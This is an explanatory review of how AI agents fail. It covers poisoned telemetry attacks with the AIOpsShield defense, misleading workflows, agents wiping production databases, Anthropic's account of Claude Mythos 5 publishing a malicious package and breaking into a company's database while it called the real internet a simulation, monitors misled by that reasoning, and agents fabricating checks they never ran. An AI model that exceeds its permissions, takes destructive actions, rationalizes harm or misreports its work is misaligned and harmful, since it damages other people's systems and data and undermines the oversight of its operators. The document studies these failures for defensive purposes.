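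Pasquini and colleagues' own defense, AIOpsShield, masks text that could come from an attacker, without trying to recognize whether it is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends harmless marked requests and records where the marks appear in the telemetry. From then on, it replaces whatever appears in those places with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user failed to log in forty times. With this defense in place, none of the attacks worked, and the agent solved 17 of 36 ordinary repair tests, compared with 18 without it.

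AIOpsShield's setup can miss places that need masking, and some logs have no regular structure to mask. AIOpsShield also removes only text, so it would not help with the library example, where the attacker falsifies the success rates.

In the server attack, an attentive operator had a simple clue: the error log contained advice on repairs, which doesn't belong in an error log. In the library example, the clues are in the pattern of reports. One customer might account for 90% of the library's failures, or the number of reports received might not match the number sent.

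### Following a bad procedure

Developers often give a controller a *workflow*, a list of goals to reach in order, and let it choose the tool calls for each goal. A workflow helps if it is better than the plan the model would have made itself, but a bad one can lead a capable model away from a solution it would have found alone.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by giving models the same tasks with different workflows. Another model wrote the workflows, and a separate check confirmed that the good ones were valid, the bad ones were plausible and none contained the answer. A *partial* workflow contained only good opening steps, while a *mixed* workflow followed those same steps with misleading ones.

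The researchers tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 on mathematics, programming, web search and tool use, which makes 12 pairs of model and task. Compared with no workflow, good workflows raised the score in 8 of the 12 pairs. Bad workflows lowered it in all 12, by between 2.3 and 43.3 percentage points. The largest drop was Gemini's in mathematics, from 76.7% to 33.3%. These were the scores for tool use:

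| Model | No workflow | Good | Bad | Partial | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.4% | 80.3% | 65.6% | 84.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.3% | 83.0% | 57.3% | 83.6% | 70.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.6% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 62.9% | 54.2% |

Partial workflows did at least as well as complete ones here, so a good beginning was enough. Replacing the missing steps with misleading ones lowered scores by 7 to 13 points. Overall, mixed workflows did worse than partial ones in 10 of the 12 pairs. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because scores outside tool use move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests about 30 tasks of each kind.

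Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that models keep relying on a workflow after it becomes unreliable. Their results on mixed workflows don't quite establish this, because misleading steps also hurt performance when no good steps came before them. The drop may therefore come from a general susceptibility to bad guidance rather than from reliance built up over earlier steps. Larger models were no safer. On competition mathematics, a bad workflow lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 20 points and Qwen3-8B's by 26.7.

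The researchers then trained two small models to resist bad workflows. In the first stage, each training example combined a task x and a bad workflow W⁻ with a correct solution τ⁺, and training minimized

L = −E[log π(τ⁺ | x, W⁻)].

This training makes the correct solution more likely despite the bad advice. But because the examples contain no good workflows, a model that ignores every workflow would score as well as one that ignores only the bad ones. The second stage used reinforcement learning, again with only bad workflows, and rewarded the model for solving the task by any route.

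| Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics | No workflow | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| After the first stage | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| After both stages | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |

The first stage made the model much more resistant to bad workflows, but good ones no longer helped it. Relative to the score with no workflow, the second stage restored about half of the original benefit from good workflows but removed about three-quarters of the new resistance to bad ones. On a simulated shopping site, Qwen3.5-9B kept nearly all of its resistance after both stages, but its gain from good workflows fell from 10.4 points to 2.8. The training therefore made the models rely less on advice without making them much better at judging which advice to follow.

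The trained mathematics model was also slightly better at handling false notes about past events, which it could check against an archive of the original records. Before training, it scored 95.6% with accurate notes, 21.1% with no notes and 10.0% with false ones. After both training stages, it looked in the archive in 74.4% of runs with false notes, up from 65.6%, but its score with false notes rose only to 13.3%.

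The models could have found the evidence against the false notes with one tool call. The evidence against a bad workflow lies mostly in the task itself, which the models could often complete unaided. An operator who saw that several steps had made no progress would have reason to question the workflow. Running a few tasks without it would show whether it helps.

### The wrong database

Bad guidance can also come from a tool's own error messages. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes database tools that block a destructive change but include the option for overriding the block in the same message. Madden leads the engineering team behind Prisma, one of these tools, and is promoting a safer version of it.

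Developers usually keep a test database separate from the live one, and a settings file sets which one their tools use. In one of Madden's examples, someone wanted to add a single field to a database. The agent overrode a warning, and the tool deleted 87 tables from the live database because the settings file pointed there. The same command might have done no lasting harm on a test database. Prisma links this case to a bug report about Claude Code.

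Madden also mentions a second incident, which is easy to confuse with the first. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes it more fully. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes before use, and the agent gave it the address of the live database. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the incident to July 28, 2026.

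In the 87-table case, the settings file pointed to the wrong place, while in the 22-table case the agent entered the live database's address where the tool expected a disposable one. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test one, or it may not have known that the command would wipe the data there. It then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame, and the developer recovered most of the data.

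An agent can also be wrong about what a command does. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that found a live database's password in a stray settings file, then wiped the data with a command it had described in its notes as read-only. The AI Incident Database also lists a report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a live database during local testing, so the problem isn't limited to one company's models.

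The evidence in these cases was plain but easy to overlook. The database's address was in the settings file or in the command itself, and a quick query would have shown real customers' records. Prisma's instructions warn against giving the same address for the main and shadow databases. People miss this too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, the developer azarapersi reports personally running the same command with the same mistake and losing every table.

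Software can make the check more reliably than either. According to Madden, the new version of Prisma doesn't use a shadow database, and it marks each database with the version of its structure. A planned change won't run unless the mark matches the version it was written for. This should catch many wrong addresses, but a test database and a live one at the same version would carry the same mark. Labeling each database "live" or "test" would distinguish them.

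### Tests that reached the real internet

In these cases, the agents apparently never checked what environment they were in. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had evidence that they were in real systems and mostly explained it away. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises. The models ran for 10 to 34 hours without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

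| Model | False premise | Evidence against it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was part of the simulation | Working public services; outside machines that installed its package | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | Genuine security certificates; a real company's name | It recognized the company and stopped |
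| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with nearly the same name as the target was part of the exercise | Hundreds of real users' records; no grant of permission | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organizations' machines belonged to the exercise | Signs that the machines were unrelated, which it noted briefly | It used up its budget of text |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most serious. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of the machines leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to enter a company's database.

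To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognized the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. It described most of the others as part of the simulation and didn't say whether the rest were real. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

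Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. When it added hints that the target was real just before the model committed to the upload, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit notice that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original upload every time, and the model still looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of those replays.

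A reminder to stay within the exercise worked best when it was the last thing in the context, where it stopped the model 90% of the time. With three more steps between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped the model only 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already started it. If so, a warning at the start of a long unattended run may have little effect by the time it is needed.

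It is unclear whether Mythos 5 really held a mistaken belief. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents largely as operational failures in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its confidence in that explanation because the explanation had relied on the models' own statements. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise, and it contradicted itself under further questioning. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading, but concluded that it interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue the task. If a model is looking for reasons to continue, better evidence may not change its behavior as it would if the model were honestly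 mistaken.

The internal research model did investigate, spending about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a replica. It later broke into another organization's system and stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In every replay where Anthropic offered it a penalty-free way to end an impossible task, it took that option within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the run going.

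Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real and acted on the assumption that it had permission. Evidence that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the company's system (67% of replays, compared with 69%). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The useful evidence for this model therefore concerned permission, not whether the company was real.

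Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Models often train in simulations, which may lead them to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic also regrets leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake. They were right, so the figures may not predict their behavior in a real system.

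A false premise can also mislead whoever monitors the run. When one of Anthropic's monitoring models could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Connection records would have been more reliable evidence. Anthropic later searched its archives, starting with signs such as public internet addresses, and found all four incidents again. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th, so an operator watching its outgoing connections would have had more than 1,300 actions to stop it.

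## Harmful orderings of acceptable steps

A run can do damage even when the controller understands each tool and has permission for each call, if it makes the calls in the wrong order. This differs from the database deletions and security exercises above, where the controller was wrong about where it was working or what a command would do. In the sales example, deleting the working files is part of the job, but if the controller deletes them before building the report from them, the figures are lost.

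An *ordering constraint* requires one action to happen before another. People often leave such constraints out of their instructions because they seem too obvious to mention. For example, a manager who asks for a report and a tidy-up doesn't add that the tidy-up comes last.

### The same three calls in two orders

Suppose a shop wants to move last year's orders out of its database and keep them in a file. The controller has one tool that backs up the orders table to a file, one that checks the backup against the table, and one that deletes everything in the table.

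| Step | Safe order | Harmful order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back up: the file now holds 40,000 orders | Delete: the table is now empty |
| 2 | Verify: the file matches the table | Back up: the file now holds no orders |
| 3 | Delete: the table is empty, but the file holds 40,000 orders | Verify: the file matches the table |

Both runs make the same three calls, and every call succeeds. Verification passes even in the harmful order, because an empty file matches an empty table. The controller can truthfully report that it backed up the orders, verified the backup and emptied the table, so the loss is a silent failure.

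Now suppose the harness inspects each call by itself before running it. Let f(a) be 1 if the check allows call a and 0 if it blocks it. A run gets through only if the check allows every call:

F(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = f(a₁) × f(a₂) × … × f(aₙ).

F multiplies the values of f for each call, so the order of the calls doesn't change the result. With B for the backup, V for the verification and D for the deletion, F(B, V, D) = F(D, B, V). A check based on F therefore can't allow the safe run, which deletes last, and block the harmful one, which deletes first. If it blocks the deletion to stop the harmful run, it stops the safe run too. Improving f doesn't help, because the two runs contain the same calls and differ only in their order.

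The constraint belongs to the whole sequence. Write p ≺ q for "p must precede q". A run satisfies this if

for every j with aⱼ = q, there is some i < j with aᵢ = p.

A run satisfies V ≺ D if it never deletes anything, and violates it if it deletes without ever verifying. The shop needs both B ≺ V and V ≺ D, and only one of the six possible orders satisfies both. B ≺ D alone would allow three orders, including backing up, deleting and then verifying, an order in which the controller discovers a faulty backup only after destroying the original.

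*AgentLTL* (2026) describes linear temporal logic as the standard formal language for rules of this kind, and *MENTOR* (2026) also uses it for the order of tool calls. In this logic, the deletion rule is ¬D W V, where ¬D means "no deletion" and W ("weak until") means that ¬D must hold until V happens, or for the whole run if V never happens.

### What a check has to remember

A check needs very little memory to enforce V ≺ D (verification before deletion). It can store one yes-or-no value, change it to "yes" when a verification succeeds, and block deletions while it is "no". The value has to refer to the same table as the deletion, since a backup of the customer list doesn't make it safe to delete the orders. It should change only when the tool reports success, because calling the verification tool doesn't guarantee that the verification succeeds.

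The value must also go back to "no" when the data changes. A backup that the controller verified on Monday doesn't contain Tuesday's orders. If r is any action that changes what p checked, the stronger rule is

for every j with aⱼ = q, there is some i < j with aᵢ = p, and no k between i and j with aₖ = r.

A check sometimes doesn't have to remember earlier calls, because an outside system already stores the information it needs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) distinguishes a call that is wrong in the current state, such as canceling a flight that has already left, from a call that lacks a required earlier step, such as canceling a flight before looking up its details. The airline's database shows whether a flight has left, but probably not whether the controller has looked at the booking, because reading a record usually leaves it unchanged. The check would need the history of calls to detect a skipped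 lookup.

A developer could instead give the whole trajectory to a second language model and ask whether the steps were in order. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested models on a simple version of this task, with complete records and explicit rules. Their accuracy fell as the two events got further apart, as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and as more happened at each step. A model would therefore be least reliable on long, busy runs. Ordinary code doesn't have this weakness, but it still depends on correct event labels.

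An attacker can also exploit this gap by assembling harmful chains from calls that each look harmless, as STAC showed in 2025. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports a success rate of over 90% for such attacks and acknowledges that its own rules, which judge each call in isolation, don't cover them. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues that a defense has to consider the preceding steps.

### Why order matters

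One step often provides information that should decide whether another goes ahead. Suppose a customer asks an agent to send an order to a new address. If the agent changes the address before checking the customer's identity, a failed check may come too late to stop the parcel.

Acting before checking causes the same problem. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from procedural manuals, including one for buying office hardware. An employee asks for a monitor that is in stock, and the manual says to check the company's stock before ordering. An agent that orders first makes a valid call to a tool it is allowed to use, but the company pays for a new monitor when it already has one.

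In the shop's case, the second step destroys what the first one needs. In physical work, the first step may make the second safe, as when someone releases the pressure in a pressure cooker before opening it.

An acceptable step can also rule out a better one. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of hiking boots from the same order. If only one request was possible, the customer preferred the exchange. GPT-4.1 submitted the return first. The shop's system accepted it and changed the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", then refused the exchange because the order no longer counted as delivered. Another model, o4-mini, got the exchange accepted. Both runs passed the test's official check on actions, which covered only whether the model had called the exchange tool, not whether the shop had accepted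 the exchange.

### Ordering in physical tasks

Robots that cook and clean face many such constraints. *SAFEMIND* (2025) tests models that plan for household robots, and divides safety rules into three kinds:

| Kind | Requirement | Formal condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A condition φ holds in every state s | φ(sₜ) = 1 for all t | A blade spins while a hand is inside |
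| Causal | Action p comes before action q | index(p) < index(q) | The robot opens a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure |
| Temporal | Action a falls within a time window | t₁ ≤ tₐ ≤ t₂ | The robot should turn off the stove within two steps but takes five |

The causal rules constrain the order of steps. Checking the kitchen's present state is enough to enforce a factual rule, but a causal rule also requires a record of earlier steps, and a temporal rule requires a count of steps or a clock.

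In 498 of the benchmark's 5,558 samples, the instruction contains three or four subtasks that are safe only in a certain order. The instruction gives no order or the wrong one, so the model has to work it out. For example, it should fill a pot with water before turning on the stove, so that the pot doesn't heat up empty. Another 750 samples state their safety rules explicitly. The models saw a generated picture of the scene and wrote a list of actions, which GPT-4 judged without a robot carrying them out.

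| Model | Safe, order not given | Completed, order not given | Safe, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64.3% | 98.9% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.1% | 99.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.5% | 99.2% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.7% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53.9% | 96.1% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 31.0% | 84.7% | 58.7% |

GPT-4o completed almost every job in the first group, but in at least 38% of cases its plan did everything the user asked and was still unsafe. A test that measured only completion would have missed these failures. All seven models were safer when the instruction stated the rules, which suggests that they can follow a stated order of steps more reliably than they can infer one. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and the second also includes factual and temporal rules. These models date from 2024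 and 2025, and current ones may know more about kitchen hazards.

The planning method also mattered. *SAFEMIND* tested GPT-4o in five existing planning systems on a slightly smaller set of tasks. When the order wasn't given, the share of safe plans ranged from 15.1% to 67.3%. MLDT, which splits a job into subgoals and plans each one independently, scored lowest. Its plans for different subgoals can overlap or conflict, and the system probably doesn't compare the order of steps across them. ReAct, which reasons before each action, scored 52.7%, lower than GPT-4o without a planning system.

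The benchmark's developers also built SafeMindAgent, which checks the task, the plan and each action against written safety rules. It raised the share of safe plans to 78.5%, and to 98% for causal rules that the instruction stated. The developers derived its rules from 300 of the benchmark's tasks, which they left out of the test, so it may do less well on unfamiliar hazards. Temporal rules were the hardest for every system, perhaps because the models miscounted steps.

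### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems behind DataTalks.Club, a site that runs free courses in data engineering. They included a database with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in the newsletter alexeyondata. He added further details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

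Grigorev managed the site's servers with Terraform, a program that creates cloud servers, databases and networks from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a *state file*, and its "destroy" command deletes everything listed in that file.

| Step | What happened | Why it seemed acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grigorev told Claude Code to add a new website to the course site's Terraform project | Sharing a network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month |
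| 2 | Claude Code ran Terraform on a new laptop that had no state file, and Terraform began to create everything again | Grigorev thought the state file was stored online |
| 3 | Grigorev stopped the run and told Claude Code to delete only the new duplicates | The live systems would stay untouched |
| 4 | Grigorev copied the real state file from the old computer and told Claude Code about the archive | He thought the cleanup was over and wanted the agent to compare the two sets of systems |
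| 5 | Claude Code unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the real one | Terraform needed the real record to manage the course site |
| 6 | Claude Code ran the destroy command | Terraform had created the duplicates, so it could remove them |

Claude Code had advised against step 1 and recommended a separate Terraform project for the new website, but Grigorev overruled it. Claude Code itself proposed the destroy command, saying it would be cleaner and simpler than deleting the duplicates individually.

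According to Rootly, Grigorev was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, so in step 2 Terraform was already creating systems while he wondered why it had planned a hundred of them instead of five or six. He didn't notice that the state file was replaced in step 5. In step 6 he saw the proposal to use the destroy command and found it logical. He says in both accounts that he didn't stop it, and according to Rootly's summary of the interview, he approved the command.

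Claude Code deleted the course site by restoring the real state file and then running the destroy command. The opposite order should have removed the duplicates and left the site running, because before step 5 the current state file described only the newly created systems. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file caused the duplicates, but it didn't make the destroy command dangerous.

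A check on individual commands would probably not have prevented this, because unpacking an archive is routine and the destroy command was a reasonable way to remove duplicates until the state file changed. The process lacked the stronger rule above, under which the agent lists what the command will delete before running it and nothing changes the state file in between. In the interview, Grigorev recalls asking for a list before Claude Code deleted the duplicates one by one, but a list from that stage would have been out of date by step 6.

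Grigorev accepts the blame. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have put the live state file in the working folder and then run the destroy command, because he knows exactly what that does. But Claude Code carried out both steps, and he was aware of only the second.

Grigorev also had no independent backup. He expected to restore the database from Amazon's nightly copies, but deleting the database had deleted them too. Amazon still held one copy that he couldn't see, and restored it after 24 hours. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform, tests every night that he can restore one, and stores the state file online. He also reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

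### How often agents get the order wrong in office work

Existing tests give only a rough idea of how common ordering errors are. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In a typical task, the agent might have to find two copies of a file, delete the misfiled one and label the other. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked 4,032 runs for 31 kinds of error, including "performing actions in wrong sequence", which the researchers classed separately from leaving a step out.

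However, they reported this error only as part of a broad category, "reasoning failures", which includes 15 other errors such as confusing dates or misreading "except". This category appeared in 53.6% of runs, ranging from 32.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 86.5% for Llama 4 Scout. How much of it comes from ordering errors is unknown. The main score doesn't reveal them either, because it compares the data before and after a run. An agent that changes an address and then checks the customer's identity can leave exactly the same data as one that checks first.

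Anand and colleagues published a more direct measurement in May 2026. Their 285 tasks cover six areas, including airline bookings, retail and purchasing, and come with rules about which calls an agent must make, must avoid or must make in a certain order. Six models attempted each task five times and failed about 10,900 checks in total:

| Reason for the failure | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
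| The agent never made a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent never made a call that an ordering rule refers to | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted options | 105 | 1% |

By this count, agents rarely make the right calls in the wrong order, but the 2% is best read as a minimum. In 76% of the failures, agents left out a required call, and that can violate an ordering rule too. For example, an agent that deletes data without ever verifying the backup violates V ≺ D. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) classifies errors this way, and counts writing before the required lookups as an "incorrect tool sequence". Most of the calls that agents often skipped in *MANTRA* were lookups like these, such as checking the stock or reading an item's details, so many of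 the 76% may also be ordering violations.

In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6, the strongest of the six models overall, looked up the customer, the order and the products in six calls. In all five attempts, it found that the order could no longer be changed and correctly left it alone. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 8B, tried to change the order immediately after reading it and failed all five times.

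Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent called a tool that changes something before any tool that only reads:

| Area | Qwen3.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cabin safety | 38.1% | 35.2% | 56.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| Doctor's procedures from a video game | 29.8% | 25.1% | 19.1% | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| Phone company support | 20.0% | 38.1% | 20.0% | 34.2% | 40.6% |
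| Airline bookings | 0.0% | 4.5% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 15.5% |
| Retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Acting first isn't always wrong, since a cabin crew may need to make an announcement before looking anything up, but it was common even for Qwen3.6. The models tested are mostly small, and the strongest models of December 2026 may do better. *LEANGUARD* reports a lower figure for rule-breaking in general, from a separate test of customer-service agents. Without any guard, 9.7% of runs broke a policy, and missing an earlier step was one of five kinds of violation.

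Anand and colleagues suggest that reading before writing explains much of Qwen3.6's lead, and that smaller models could learn the habit. Qwen3.6 averaged 4.13 lookups in its successful retail runs, compared with 1.84 to 2.56 for the other models. The retail results also show that a single lookup isn't enough. Gemma 4 never wrote before reading in retail, but it succeeded in only 28.8% of attempts. In the failed swap, it followed the general rule by reading the order first, but skipped the item lookups that the manual required.

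## How one early error spreads through a run

A controller that skips a lookup or believes an incomplete table may still have thirty steps to go. People often estimate the risk over a whole run with a simple formula. If the controller gets each step right with probability p, the chance that it gets all n steps right is

P(no errors in n steps) = pⁿ.

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a twenty-step job correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

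Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the two assumptions behind the formula. The first is that errors are independent, so each step has the same chance of going wrong whatever happened before it. The second is that the model never repairs an error, so a single one ruins the run. Under these assumptions, the length of run that succeeds with probability s is about

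H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing a run of 14 steps. At 99% the run can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look small on a test of single steps, but it would allow runs ten times as long.

Neither assumption holds for real agents. Errors tend to follow other errors, and agents do repair some of them.

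### After the first mistake

The most detailed evidence comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), who studied 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Of these, 1,851 were jobs done through a computer's command line, 565 were repairs to real software and 102 were analyses of biological data. The command-line and software-repair runs came from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. They averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

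Human annotators checked the label, correct or wrong, on every step in the software and computer-use runs. A step counts as wrong if it commits the agent to something, is mistaken given the evidence available at that point, and leads away from any solution. The *first mistake* is the earliest such step. Two annotators looked for it independently and agreed well on its position (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect). For the biology runs, the annotators marked only the first mistake.

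In 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never recovered from the first one, meaning that it didn't solve the task. In 38.5% it never acknowledged that mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on regardless, either taking further actions or declaring the job done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the "failure signature", though it occurred in only 13.7% of these runs.

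How often agents recovered from a mistake depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents that made a mistake in software repair still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% in computer use. Better error detection doesn't explain the difference, because the software agents' reasoning showed no recognition of the error in 76% of cases, while the computer-use agents usually noticed theirs. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't.

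Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test shows that something is wrong and a passing test confirms the fix, even if the agent never works out where it went wrong. Many command-line tasks have no such test. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't add or remove tests to check it, and the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

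The mistakes that start a failure differ from the ones that follow. Errors of reasoning and planning, such as a false assumption or a strategy that can't work, made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Someone who read only the end of a failed run might therefore try to fix the many rejected commands there, when the cause was a wrong belief many steps earlier. Language models classified the mistakes, and two of them agreed fairly well on the broad family of each mistake (0.66) but poorly on its exact type (0.30).

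In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up from several weak decisions, none of them clearly wrong. Methods that look for one decisive error will miss these failures.

In software and computer use, the last step also looked correct in 84.1% of failed runs (one figure in the paper gives 83.5%). That number includes every failed run in which no step was wrong. Excluding those runs, the published rates imply that about 41% of failed software runs and 78% of failed computer-use runs ended on a correct step. A correct last step doesn't necessarily mean the agent falsely reported success, since it can run out of time while doing something sensible. In either case, a check on the last step alone would find nothing wrong.

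### A two-state model of a run

With the step labels, we don't have to assume that errors at different steps are independent. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

A simple model with these rates is a *two-state chain*. At each step the run is in one of two states, correct or wrong, and the chance of each state at the next step depends only on the present one. Let a be the chance of going from correct to wrong, and b the chance of going from wrong to correct. In software a = 0.030 and b = 1 − 0.404 = 0.596. In computer use a = 0.053 and b = 1 − 0.581 = 0.419. Then

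average length of a streak of wrong steps = 1/b,

share of steps that are wrong in the long run = a/(a + b).

The table compares the chain with the actual labels, and with the independence formula at the same overall error rate.

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average streak of wrong steps, from the chain | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of steps wrong, from the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps wrong, actual | 4.3% | 10.9% |
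| 30-step runs with no wrong step, from the formula pⁿ | 27% | 3% |
| 30-step runs with no wrong step, from the chain | 40% | 20% |
| Runs with no wrong step, actual (about 30 steps on average) | 54% | 55% |

The formula underestimates how many runs stay free of errors. Errors cluster, so the same number of wrong steps falls in fewer runs, leaving more runs clean and the others with several errors each. An average error rate can therefore be misleading. When 11% of an agent's steps are wrong, more than half of its 30-step runs can still be free of errors, although we might expect nearly every run to contain one.

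The chain is also too pessimistic, which points to its main limit. It assumes the same rates for every run, but runs differ a lot. Variation in length accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Some tasks are harder and some models are weaker, so wrong steps are concentrated in particular runs. Part of the jump from 5.3% to 58.1% may therefore arise because wrong steps are more common in difficult runs, and the labels can't separate this from the effect of the error itself.

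The chain also uses the same rates at every step, and each step depends only on the one before it. An agent that has been failing for ten steps may be in a worse position than one that has just made an error, but the chain assigns both the same probabilities for the next step.

### Why a failure outlasts the wrong steps

Most runs with a mistake never recover, even though a streak of wrong steps lasts only about two steps. Each label describes a single step, so a step can be labeled correct while the damage from earlier steps remains.

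In the sales example, the controller totals three weeks of records as if they were a full month. It then lays out the table, writes a covering note and sends the email. Each of these later steps is reasonable given the total in the context, so an annotator could label them all correct. In the chain, the run would then be back in the correct state after one wrong step, even though the wrong total is in the report and note that the director received.

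An error can persist in a file, as the wrong total does in the report. It can also persist in a plan, when the controller chooses a method that can't work and then carries out each part of it competently. Or it can persist as a false belief, as when the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" kept waiting for a reply to a question Alex had never received.

After a mistake, returning to correct steps is much easier than recovering. In computer use, the step after a wrong one is correct 42% of the time, but only 19% of runs with a mistake end with the task solved. To describe recovery, the chain would need another state for runs in which the current step is correct but something it relies on is not. A run would leave this state only when the agent repaired the damage. Rahman and colleagues didn't label damage separately, so their data don't give the rates for this kind of chain.

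The mix of mistakes changes over a run as this account would predict. In the first third of a run, 58% of mistakes were new and the rest followed from earlier errors. In the last third, 39% were new.

### Evidence that nobody uses

An agent can correct a wrong belief if something in the context contradicts it. Wang and colleagues, who described the Alex Turner run, looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required web searches or programming. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, where it entered and what happened to any evidence against it.

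Faults usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the 88 runs where the researchers could measure this. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in the agents' own picture of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. Bad decisions made with adequate information were the largest group of faults (42%). Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent invented a fact or reported a check it had never carried out. In 11%, agents misread or ignored what a tool returned, and these errors usually took longer to surface than fabrications did.

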